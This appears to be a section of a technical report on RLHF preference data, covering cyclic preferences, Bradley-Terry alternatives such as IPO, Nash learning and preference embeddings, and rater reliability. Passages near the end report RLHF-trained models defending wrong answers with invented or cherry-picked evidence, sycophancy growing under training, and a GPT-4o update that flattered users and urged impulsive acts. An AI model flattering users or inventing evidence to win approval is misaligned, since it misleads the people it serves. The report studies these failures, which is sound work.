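If three raters each rank three answers at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations (5.6%) produce a majority cycle. For a very large group of raters the share is 8.8%, and it rises with the number of answers. Real raters agree more often than random ones, which should make cycles rarer.

The usual RLHF datasets provide little evidence of how often people's preferences form cycles. To observe a cycle among three answers, a developer needs choices on all three pairs, and many datasets have only one pair per prompt. InstructGPT's raters judged several answers to each prompt, but they ranked them, which rules out cycles.

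Where all three choices exist, a cycle may still be noise. Take three answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and suppose that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Three independent choices then form a cycle 13% of the time. If the answers are equally good, the figure is 25%. What the model rules out is a cycle that favors one direction:

$$\frac{P(A\succ B)\,P(B\succ C)\,P(C\succ A)}{P(B\succ A)\,P(C\succ B)\,P(A\succ C)}=e^{(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)}=1$$

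In the two-in-three example this ratio is 8. If the three choices are independent, they form a cycle in one direction 30% of the time and in the other direction 4% of the time. Telling a real cycle from noise therefore takes repeated choices between the same answers.

When AI models judged long answers to questions in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports 10.8% for Llama-3-8B. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) counts the share of whole preference graphs that contain at least one cycle. This gives much higher rates, such as 61% (100 of 164 graphs) in its worked example. Ten answers form 120 triples, so a graph of ten answers can easily contain a cycle even if few triples do.

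Chawla and colleagues did collect repeated choices, asking seven open-weight models to compare every pair in sets of 50 items, with four wordings of the question and both orders of presentation. They then tested the rule that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. This rule holds whenever choices come from fixed scores plus independent noise of the same kind for every item. Nearly every combination of model and task broke it by more than chance could explain, even within a single wording and order.

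Some of those tasks had correct answers, however, such as choosing which of two American cities has more people. In that task, 13.8% of DeepSeek-R1 14B's triples that included Denver broke the rule, compared with 5.7% on average. Such inconsistencies are mistakes about population rather than unusual preferences. AI judges' cycle rates are therefore a poor guide to how often people have cyclic preferences, though they matter to developers who use such judges in place of human raters.

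### When all the labels agree

The Bradley-Terry model can also cause problems when preferences do form a ranking. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that when raters always choose A over B, the fitted score gap becomes infinite and the KL penalty stops restraining the policy, however large the penalty's weight $\beta$ is.

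Small samples make unanimity common. If 80% of raters prefer A, three labels all agree 52% of the time, and with only one label per pair, every pair is unanimous.

RLHF suffers less from this than DPO. In practice, a reward model's scores don't grow toward infinity, partly because developers regularize the model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting keeps the policy near its starting point. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks that protection, although stopping training early helps.

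They trace the problem to the log-odds, which grow without limit as a preference approaches 100%. To avoid this, they write a more general objective:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}})$$

Here $\mu$ is a fixed policy that supplies rival answers, and $\Psi$ turns a probability of winning into a reward. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and $\Psi$ is the log-odds, the best policy is the one that RLHF and DPO aim for. Identity preference optimization, or IPO, uses the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. Its loss is

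$$L_{\text{IPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_{\text{comp}}}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

DPO keeps pushing the two log-ratios apart, while IPO stops when they differ by $1/(2\beta)$ and pulls them back if they overshoot. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the target difference is 5, so a unanimous preference changes the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by a factor of $e^5$, or 148. If raters prefer A only 73% of the time, the conflicting labels partly cancel and the factor settles at about 10, compared with 22,000 under DPO.

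The team tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four answers. In one problem, where one answer had never won, DPO drove that answer's probability to zero at every setting of $\beta$, while IPO reduced it gradually. IPO doesn't help with cycles, though, because it still rewards each answer with one number, its average chance of beating the rival answers. If $\mu$ produces all answers equally often, that number ranks them by Borda count, and the three answers in the cycle tie again.

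### Judging two answers together

A model has to take both answers as input to represent a cycle. A *pairwise preference model* takes the prompt and two answers and outputs the probability that a rater chooses the first. Munos and colleagues suggest starting from a language model prompted to say which answer is better, then training it on human choices. Its outputs for different pairs don't have to be consistent with a single ranking, so it can learn a probability of 67% for all three pairs in the cycle.

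They also expect such a model to depend less on which answers are in the data. Adding a green door changed the scores of the red and blue doors, but not how many raters chose red over blue. With limited data, the model's accuracy on a pair still depends on how many similar pairs it was trained on.

Judging answers in pairs takes more computation than scoring them one at a time. A reward model scores 16 answers in 16 passes, but a pairwise model needs 120 passes to compare them all. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that the order of the two answers affects the pairwise model's prediction, even if developers shuffle the order during training. Averaging over both orders removes the effect but doubles the number of passes to 240.

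### A policy that no other policy beats

A pairwise model leaves the policy without a score to maximize. Munos and colleagues propose treating training as a game between two policies, in which each tries to write the answer that raters would choose. They look for

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a rater prefers an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium. Because the game is the same for both players, no rival can beat this policy more than half the time. In the two-in-three cycle, a policy that always writes A loses to one that always writes C in 67% of comparisons. A policy that writes each answer a third of the time wins exactly half of its comparisons against any rival.

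The equilibrium also changes smoothly as the mix of raters changes. Suppose that, of the three groups that each care about one pair, the group that prefers A to B makes up 30% of raters and the other two make up 35% each. B then has the highest Bradley-Terry score, so RLHF without a KL penalty trains the model to always write B. If the first group grows to 36% and the others shrink to 32% each, RLHF trains the model to always write A instead. The Nash policy moves only from 35% A, 35% B and 30% C to 32% A, 32% B and 36% C. Munos and colleagues think the Nash policy reflects the diversity of raters better.

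The policy with the highest average reward can differ from the one that wins the most comparisons, even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. In an example from their appendix, answers A, B and C have scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69. One policy writes A two thirds of the time and B one third, for an average reward of 0.73. Another always writes C, for 0.69. Raters still choose the second policy's answer 50.5% of the time. The first policy has the higher average because B's high score makes up for A's frequent narrow losses. Always writing B would be best by both measures, so they conflict only when something prevents the policy from doing that, as the size of its network might.

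Their training method, Nash-MD, works as follows:

1. The policy writes an answer to a prompt.
2. An opponent writes another. The opponent is a blend of the current policy and the SFT model, made by averaging their log-probabilities with chosen weights.
3. The preference model estimates the chance that a rater would choose the policy's answer.
4. Training makes that answer more probable if the estimate, minus a KL penalty, is above one half, and less probable if it is below.

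A policy that trains only against its latest version can cycle, moving from A to C to B and back to A. Munos and colleagues prove that training against a blend of the latest version and the SFT model makes the policy settle at the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty, in an idealized setting where training can set each answer's probability separately. Many earlier methods guarantee only that the average of all past policies settles, and using that average would require storing many copies of a large model.

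They tested the method on summaries, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. The best version trained against a blend that gave the SFT model a weight of 12.5%, and the judge preferred its summaries to those of an RLHF policy 59.8% of the time. The figure was 48.9% for training against the current policy alone and 14.8% for training against the SFT model alone. They did not tune the methods carefully, and they warn that the comparison with RLHF is not fair, because one policy learned from a preference model and the other from a reward model, and the two models may differ in quality.

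### Maximal lotteries

Voting theorists had found the same solution in the 1960s. Let $N(a,b)$ be the number of voters who prefer $a$ to $b$, and let $M$ be the table of margins $N(a,b)-N(b,a)$. A *maximal lottery* is a set of probabilities $p$ for the options such that

$$p^{\top}Mq\ge 0\quad\text{for every other set of probabilities } q$$

so no other way of drawing an option is more popular on balance. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning approximates this rule, and recommend it for language models because of its properties as a voting rule. If one answer beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks it, so the front door is blue with or without the green option. Adding rewordings of the blue answer doesn't give blue an advantage either. Only when majorities form a cycle does the rule use chance, and Ana, Bob and Carla then each get their favorite a third of the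 time.

Like other strict majority rules, the lottery always picks the answer that 51% of raters prefer, even if the other 49% prefer the alternative. The KL penalty greatly reduces this imbalance. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the regularized Nash policy produces the more popular answer only about 1.1 times as often as the other. How often the minority's answer appears then depends mostly on $\beta$, which developers choose for other reasons.

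### Giving each answer an arrow

Zhang and colleagues avoid the cost of judging every pair by having the network read each answer once and output a short list of numbers, called a *preference embedding*. In the simplest version, answer A gets two numbers, $(a_1,a_2)$, which one can draw as an arrow on a page. The log-odds that A beats B are

$$s(A\succ B)=a_1b_2-a_2b_1=|v_A|\,|v_B|\sin\alpha$$

where $|v_A|$ and $|v_B|$ are the lengths of the arrows and $\alpha$ is the counterclockwise angle from A's arrow to B's. A is the favorite whenever that angle is less than half a turn. Three arrows 120 degrees apart therefore form a cycle, and if each has a length of 0.89, the log-odds are 0.69 and each answer beats the next two times in three. If the second number is 1 for every answer, the formula reduces to $a_1-b_1$, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Longer lists work like several drawings whose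 log-odds add up, and Zhang and colleagues prove that a long enough list can represent any table of pairwise preferences.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, found a weakness in short lists. Suppose three decent answers form a cycle and a fourth is better than all of them. On the page, the fourth arrow would need the other three within half a turn counterclockwise of it, but arrows that form a cycle always spread over more than half a turn. More numbers make some such cases possible, but for any fixed length there are cycles that leave no room for a clear winner. Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary score:

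$$s(A\succ B)=(r_A-r_B)+v_A^{\top}Wv_B$$

The matrix $W$ combines the two embeddings as before. The fourth answer wins if its score is high enough, regardless of the cycle.

Such a split is always possible, and the second part need not come from an actual cycle. Suppose the log-odds are 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C, and 1 for A over C. Averaging each answer's log-odds over all three answers, with zero for itself, gives scores of 1, 0 and $-1$. The differences between these scores are 1, 1 and 2 for the same three pairs. Subtracting them from the log-odds leaves 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C, and 1 for C over A, which is a pure cycle, although raters as a group rank the answers A, B, C. If the hybrid model predicts choices better, the reason may be that odds fail to multiply as the Bradley-Terry model requires, even if the data contain no cycles.

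### Measured gains

Both teams trained their models on about 80,000 comparisons and tested whether they picked the better answer. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, and RewardBench 2 is a harder successor in which the model has to find the best of four answers. The table shows the best version of each model:

| Test | Network | Bradley-Terry | Embeddings | Score plus embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
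| RewardBench (Zhang and colleagues) | 2B | 74.85 | 82.29 | not tested |
| RewardBench (Zhang and colleagues) | 8B | 90.56 | 91.90 | not tested |
| RewardBench 2 (Huang and colleagues) | 2B | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| RewardBench 2 (Huang and colleagues) | 8B | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

The small network's gain of more than 7 points shrank to half a point on the newer test. For the larger network, embeddings alone made no difference on that test, and the hybrid gained less than a point. Differences of that size are hard to interpret. When Huang and colleagues removed their limit on the length of the arrows, the average of one 8B hybrid rose from 70.67 to 71.25 and that of another fell from 70.95 to 69.98.

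Zhang and colleagues built four datasets of cyclic choices from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates qualities such as honesty and helpfulness separately. Embeddings predicted every choice correctly, while Bradley-Terry models predicted 50% to 63% of them. This shows that embeddings can learn cycles, but because the researchers constructed the cycles themselves, it does not show that raters produce them.

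The effect on finished chat models is mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained some policies with Bradley-Terry preference models and others with embedding-based ones, then had GPT-4 Turbo compare the policies' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. The policies trained with embeddings won more often in all 12 comparisons, but they also wrote longer answers, in one case averaging 3,249 tokens against 1,969. After a correction for length, they did worse than the Bradley-Terry policies in 10 of the 12.

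Huang and colleagues report that, after correcting for length, a 9-billion-parameter model trained with their hybrid won 52.2% of comparisons, while one trained with a Bradley-Terry model won 48.8%. The preference model may not account for the whole difference, because the training methods also differed. The hybrid run began with the ranking part alone, at double weight, and gradually added the cyclic part.

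### Several rankings instead of none

Cycles may also come from mixing rankings that are each perfectly consistent, as with Ana, Bob and Carla. Chawla and colleagues tested this explanation on language models' choices. In their model, each choice begins with a random draw of one of several rankings, and a Bradley-Terry model for that ranking then determines the winner:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sum_k w_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma\big(r_{A,k}-r_{B,k}\big)\right]$$

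The weight $w_k$ is the share of choices that come from ranking $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is the chance of a random pick. In most cases this mixture predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking.

They also fitted it to human choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should hit. In the largest component, with 59% of the choices, respondents protected children and pregnant women. In another, with 26%, they protected people of high status, such as doctors and executives. The remaining 15% followed a third pattern. Moral dilemmas divide people more than most requests to a chatbot do, so these results don't show how many rankings an RLHF dataset contains. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish several rankings from a single ranking with noise correlated across items.

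If this explanation is right for human raters, the Bradley-Terry model may describe each group well and fail only on the pooled data. Separate rewards for each group would then be a better remedy than embeddings, because a model of the pooled choices can reproduce the two-in-three pattern exactly without representing that Ana wants A and Carla wants B. Separating the choices is harder when one rater switches between style and accuracy, since they all come from the same person. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) attributes cycles to near ties and subjective tasks as well as to conflicting groups. Its developers correct or down-weight inconsistent labels and keep the Bradley-Terry model.

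### The costs of giving up the score

Besides training a policy with scores, developers use them to pick the best of several answers and to filter demonstrations, and they add them to other rewards, such as programmatic checks. If preferences form a cycle, there may be no best answer to pick. A developer can rank answers by their average chance of beating the others, but this is Borda count, which again gives each answer a single score. The chance of winning also depends on the opponent, so its meaning changes as the opponent improves.

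Nash learning adds work to every training step, because a second model has to write an answer and the preference model has to compare the two answers. Embeddings avoid most of the computation needed for the comparison, but the second model still has to write an answer.

None of these methods measures how much raters care. In the Pell Grant example, a pairwise model correctly learns that 80% of users choose the answer without the information, but not how badly the other 20% need it. Without a KL penalty, the Nash policy and the maximal lottery always omit the information, just as a policy trained on Bradley-Terry scores would.

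## The case that many labels do not record a preference

Separate rewards for each group, preference embeddings and Nash learning all assume that a rater who picks an answer prefers it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is often untrue. They think developers should find out how many of their labels record a preference before deciding how to combine the labels.

### Answering without an opinion

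The argument comes from survey research. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political question months apart, their two answers were often barely related. Many respondents seemed to have answered without having an opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A rater judging a chatbot's reply to "Hello" may likewise give a label without having a preference.

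Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four kinds:

- A *non-attitude* comes from a rater who has no preference to report.
- A *constructed preference* is one that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever stands out. A neutral reply to a question about a celebrity may seem balanced one day and evasive the next.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from the task itself, for instance when a rater misunderstands it or doesn't read the answer.
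- A *genuine preference* stays much the same when the question comes back later or in other words.

Raters may also disagree because they interpret the instructions differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. They will then disagree even if they would all want the same answer for themselves. Asking them again doesn't expose the misunderstanding, because each can apply the same interpretation every time. This kind of disagreement calls for better instructions, whereas lasting differences in what people want may require separate rewards.

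Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater's inconsistent choices can be informative. A rater who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a model like Bradley-Terry can represent it. But they object that the same formula also fits a rater who has no preference, and one whose choice depends on the wording or the order of the answers.

### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Testing this requires data in which one person judged the same thing more than once, which most RLHF datasets lack. Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets that come close, PRISM and PluriHarms. Both contain ratings of single items on a 100-point scale, not choices between two answers. A rater whose use of the scale drifts by 20 points could still make the same choices between answers.

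PRISM collected people's ratings of chatbots' answers. It also compared pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. Of 683 pairs, 136 (20%) were inconsistent. The two answers were identical in only 65 of these, and in 44 of those 65 they also came from the same model. The scores in these 44 pairs differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

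The team classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. The non-attitudes include all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, but this reflects the researchers' own judgment that nobody could plausibly hold a stable preference about such an exchange. They call their classifications interpretations. Because they examined only inconsistent pairs, the counts don't show what share of all labels are non-attitudes.

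The broader claim that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to more than half of similar pairs looks doubtful. In the paper's robustness check, the rate is 54% for loosely similar prompts and 55% for identical ones. If the rate measured unsteady judgment, it should fall as the prompts become more alike. Many of these pairs probably contain different answers to the same prompt, which a careful rater should score differently.

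### Harm ratings in PluriHarms

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 150 requests to a chatbot, most of them deliberately chosen to be borderline. A hundred people each rated the harmfulness of every request from 0 to 100.

Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings within seven pairs of similar requests. In the three pairs they judged equivalent, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. But the average score for the first request was 15 points higher, so raters may have seen a difference that the researchers did not. In the other four pairs, one request seemed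 clearly worse, but 8% of the time a rater scored the milder one more than 15 points higher.

For their best-known result, the team measured how consistent each rater was within a theme, such as child harm or privacy:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio}=\frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of that rater's scores}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that a rater's scores within the theme vary as much as a random selection of that rater's scores. Most raters averaged less than 1. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that averaged 13.19 points higher than the less consistent half's.

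The paper's details support smaller effects than its summary reports. The summary says that filtering out inconsistent raters shifts mean ratings by over 13 points and flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The 13 points are the gap between the consistent and inconsistent halves of the raters, so removing one half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6. To count flips, the team repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it scored above 50. Drawing from the consistent half instead of from all raters changed the label of 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%, and drawing from the inconsistent half changed 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, which is probably where the published figure comes from. Removing a random half of the raters would also flip some labels in a dataset full of borderline cases.

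The ratio may not measure unreliability either. Suppose a theme contains a question about how to avoid self-injury and a request for self-injury methods. A rater who scores them 10 and 90 gets a high ratio, while one who scores everything in the theme 95 gets a low one. This alone could make strict raters look more consistent. The two halves produce different labels, but that doesn't show that the lenient half had no preferences.

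### How often raters agree, with others and with themselves

In pairwise comparisons, the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and a separate group of InstructGPT raters agreed 77% of the time. The researchers in the summarization project of Stiennon and colleagues also agreed about 73% of the time, even though they had defined the task themselves.

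Agreement is no higher in newer studies. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71% of the time. Agreement was higher on law than on the arts. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive and agreed 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

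If all pairs are equally hard and raters judge independently, two raters agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, where $q$ is the chance that a rater picks the more popular answer. Agreement of 73% then implies that $q$ is 84%, and agreement of 56% implies that $q$ is 67%.

Only repeat tests can distinguish lasting disagreement from wavering, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one. Participants compared two answers, one of which used personal information about them, to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so in 74% of comparisons where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". Not every change was a reversal, because participants could also switch to "about the same". With so few comparisons, the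 true overall rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%. Still, this is more direct evidence of wavering than the PRISM and PluriHarms ratings, and participants judged answers to their own questions, which hired raters seldom do.

People can be much more consistent when they describe answers than when they choose between them. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had raters score how similar two answers were. When raters saw a pair again after a long delay, in reverse order, no score changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. Yet different raters agreed poorly about similarity of meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This is what we would expect if each rater had a settled but different idea of what "similar" means.

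*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters know what they chose. Fifty people compared chatbot answers and explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. People did not object in 91% of these trials, and some praised the rejected answer. However, the swap came after the real choice, when people could no longer see the two answers side by side, and some of their explanations still fitted the original choice. A person can sincerely prefer an answer and forget a moment later which one it was, so the experiment shows that these preferences were weakly held or poorly remembered, but it does not show that they were absent.

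### Random errors and biased ones

How much unreliable labels matter depends on whether the errors point in a consistent direction. Suppose each label flips with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the answers are. If raters truly prefer the better answer with probability $p$, the share of labels in its favor is

$$p'=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)=\tfrac12+(1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

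When 10% of labels are flipped, an answer that raters prefer 88% of the time appears to win only 80% of the time, and the score gap shrinks from 2 to 1.4. A gap of 5 shrinks to 2.1, and no gap can appear larger than 2.2. But the better answer still wins more often as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the ranking by Borda count also stays the same, because every answer's wins move toward the average in the same proportion. With 10% of labels flipped, the developer needs about 56% more labels to measure a close preference as precisely as with no flips.

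Pure non-attitudes are labels chosen at random because the person has no preference. If they make up a fifth of all labels, half of them will favor the better answer by chance, so the effect is the same as reversing 10% of all labels. Ghafouri and colleagues rank non-attitudes lowest on their scale because they carry no information, but they may be the least harmful kind of bad label for training.

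Wu flipped labels at random in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, and trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the result. Flipping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average gap between the two responses' scores was more sensitive, halving when 16% of labels were wrong for a model with 86 million parameters and when 33% were wrong for one with 2 billion. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss a lot of label noise.

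Stiennon and colleagues also found that noisy labels were worth keeping. Removing labels that raters had little confidence in made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out labels from the workers who agreed least with others did not help. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected only one label per pair to cover more pairs.

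Averaging can't remove a bias that raters share. Suppose a short answer is better than a long one by 0.5 points, so that 62% of raters would choose it on its merits. If length adds 1 point to the long answer's appeal, the short answer trails by 0.5 points and wins 38% of the time. Another thousand raters with the same bias would only make the developer more certain of the wrong order, and the reward model would learn to reward length.

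### Length

Length is the best-documented case, and it accounted for part of the gain in the summarization project. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects later evidence that longer answers are chosen more often in preference datasets, and that policies trained on such data write longer answers.

The labels' bias toward longer answers can be small. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyzes, chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, but reward models may rely on length more than that difference suggests. As Wu flipped more labels, the correlation between an answer's score and its length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. It was highest when half the labels were wrong and the data contained no information about quality. Random errors can therefore strengthen a bias by weakening the other evidence a network could learn from.

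Removing the bias toward longer answers is difficult because a longer answer is sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which two methods of separating length from reward lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters preferred the longer answer. It also argues that correcting one such bias pushes training toward others that the reward model has learned. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on math answers of different lengths. An older model gave wordy answers higher scores, while some of the best recent models overcorrected and gave them lower scores.

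### Confidence and flattery

Raters can also mistake a persuasive answer for a correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes work in which models trained with RLHF learned to defend wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it invented or cherry-picked. Human approval rose while correctness barely changed.

Flattery affects labels in a similar way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts that Sharma and colleagues analyzed existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Researchers call a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*.

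Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a slight preference of this kind grows during training. Let $p$ be the probability that the starting model endorses a false claim in the user's prompt. In this report's notation, the best RLHF policy changes that probability by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers that endorse the claim, $m_0$ is the same average over answers that do not, and $Z$ is the average over all answers. Suppose the starting model endorses the claim 10% of the time, and raters prefer endorsement to correction by 55% to 45%. The score gap is then 0.2. With $\beta$ at 0.1, and all answers of the same type scoring alike, the trained policy endorses the claim 45% of the time.

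In practice, scores vary within each type, and the exponential gives the highest scores the most weight. A few very high-scoring flattering answers can therefore increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average. If a model almost never endorses false claims, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero, so training has little to amplify. Shapira and colleagues found reward gaps in favor of agreement on a substantial share of prompts, and they propose subtracting a penalty for agreement just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising.

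The best-known case in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

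The episode shows that what people approve of in the moment can be a poor guide to what is good for them. It is not direct evidence against comparisons or the Bradley-Terry model, because the new reward came from users' reactions to single answers, not from hired raters' comparisons. Before the release, OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users, and the results looked good. Such trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and usage. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

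### When one answer is clearly better

Ghafouri and colleagues concede that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, as it is in many RLHF tasks. They are concerned about questions of value, such as whether an answer is harmful, politically neutral or emotionally supportive.

Agreement rises when the difference is clear. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), raters compared replies addressed to people with dementia. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 for perfect and 0 for chance), was 0.52 overall but 0.78 when they compared a model trained for the task with an untrained one. Researchers in the summarization project agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement reached about 95%. Perhaps discussion revealed details that one of them had missed, or they talked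 each other into a shared opinion.

The hardest pairs to judge in that project were those in which both summaries came from the same RLHF-trained policy. As a model improves, more of its answers are about equally good, so developers increasingly depend on the comparisons that people make least reliably. Errors on close pairs may also harm reward models the most. When Wu flipped the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps, the reward models lost nearly all their signal, but flipping the 30% with the largest gaps preserved most of it.

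Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers show each rater some items twice. Repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget. The repeats would show how often raters change their answers, but they would not detect a consistent bias, such as a rater always choosing the more flattering response.

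## The case that the Bradley-Terry model is good enough

Because developers want a good chat model rather than an accurate theory of raters, defenders of the Bradley-Terry model can concede many of the criticisms and still argue that its scores are good enough to train on. One defense, from Xiao and colleagues, is that developers usually collect only one label per pair. A more general defense is that the scores only have to put answers in the right order.

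### Why order might be enough

Suppose the true scores of three answers are 0, 1 and 2, but a reward model gives them 0, 1 and 4. The reward model predicts that raters choose the third answer over the second 95% of the time, when the true figure is 73%. But a developer who uses the scores to pick the best of the three gets the same answer either way. Sun and colleagues call this property *order consistency*. A learned reward $\hat r$ has it if, for any two answers $A$ and $B$ with different true scores,

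$$(\hat r_A-\hat r_B)(r_A-r_B)>0$$

so that the learned gap and the true gap always have the same sign.

They also assume less about raters than the Bradley-Terry model does. They assume that raters pick the better answer at least half the time, and more often when the true gap in quality is wider. The curve relating the gap to the probability of picking the better answer can otherwise have any shape, including Thurstone's Gaussian curve or one that levels off at 95% because of misclicks. As long as the better answer wins more than half the time, the ranking that agrees with the most labels is the true one. A Bradley-Terry fit finds the same ranking if raters compare all pairs equally often and every answer has its own score, because better answers then win more of their comparisons.

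Their formal guarantee is harder to use because it applies only if the reward model reproduces more than 85% of the labels. Given how often InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other, no reward model could match more than about 84% of their choices. Even if a model reproduced 99.5% of the labels, the theorem would guarantee the right order for at most 72% of pairs.

A more basic limitation is the assumption that all raters judge by the same true reward. Order consistency addresses the objection that the logistic curve has the wrong shape, but not the objection that raters want different things, because such raters have no common order for the reward model to recover.

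### A classifier instead of the formula

If only the order matters, developers don't need the Bradley-Terry model either. Sun and colleagues propose splitting each comparison into two examples, with one answer labeled "won" and the other "lost". An ordinary classifier then learns to predict from a single answer whether it won, and the log-odds of its prediction serve as the reward.

In the front-door example, red won 7 of its 10 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so the classifier's scores would be 0.85, 0.41 and $-1.39$. The Bradley-Terry scores were 1.55, 1.24 and 0. The gaps differ but the order is the same, because both methods rank the colors by how often they win. The classifier therefore ranks answers as the Borda count does and is open to the same objections. Its scores also don't adjust for the strength of an answer's opponents, so a good answer that raters compared only with better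 ones gets a low score.

Sun and colleagues tested both methods in more than 12,000 runs. They used three open language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, each with and without SFT, and prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing reward model compared the answers in place of human raters, and the team added errors to its choices. They trained small reward models on 5,000 to 40,000 of these comparisons and used each one to pick the best of 500 answers to every test prompt. The existing reward model scored the picks.

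Classifiers did better overall, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The Bradley-Terry models' performance fell faster as the share of wrong labels rose toward 38%. At a fixed level of noise, classifiers did better for every amount of data.

However, the labels were correct with probability $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the size of the true gap between the two answers' scores and $\beta$ here stands for the rater's skill. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with all scores multiplied by $\beta$. The model's assumptions therefore held at every noise level, so false assumptions cannot explain why it did worse on noisy labels. The runs show how the methods cope with more errors, but not how they cope with raters who disagree or have cyclic preferences. Picking the best of 500 answers also uses only the order of the scores, so the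 test could not reveal any harm from errors in the gaps between them.

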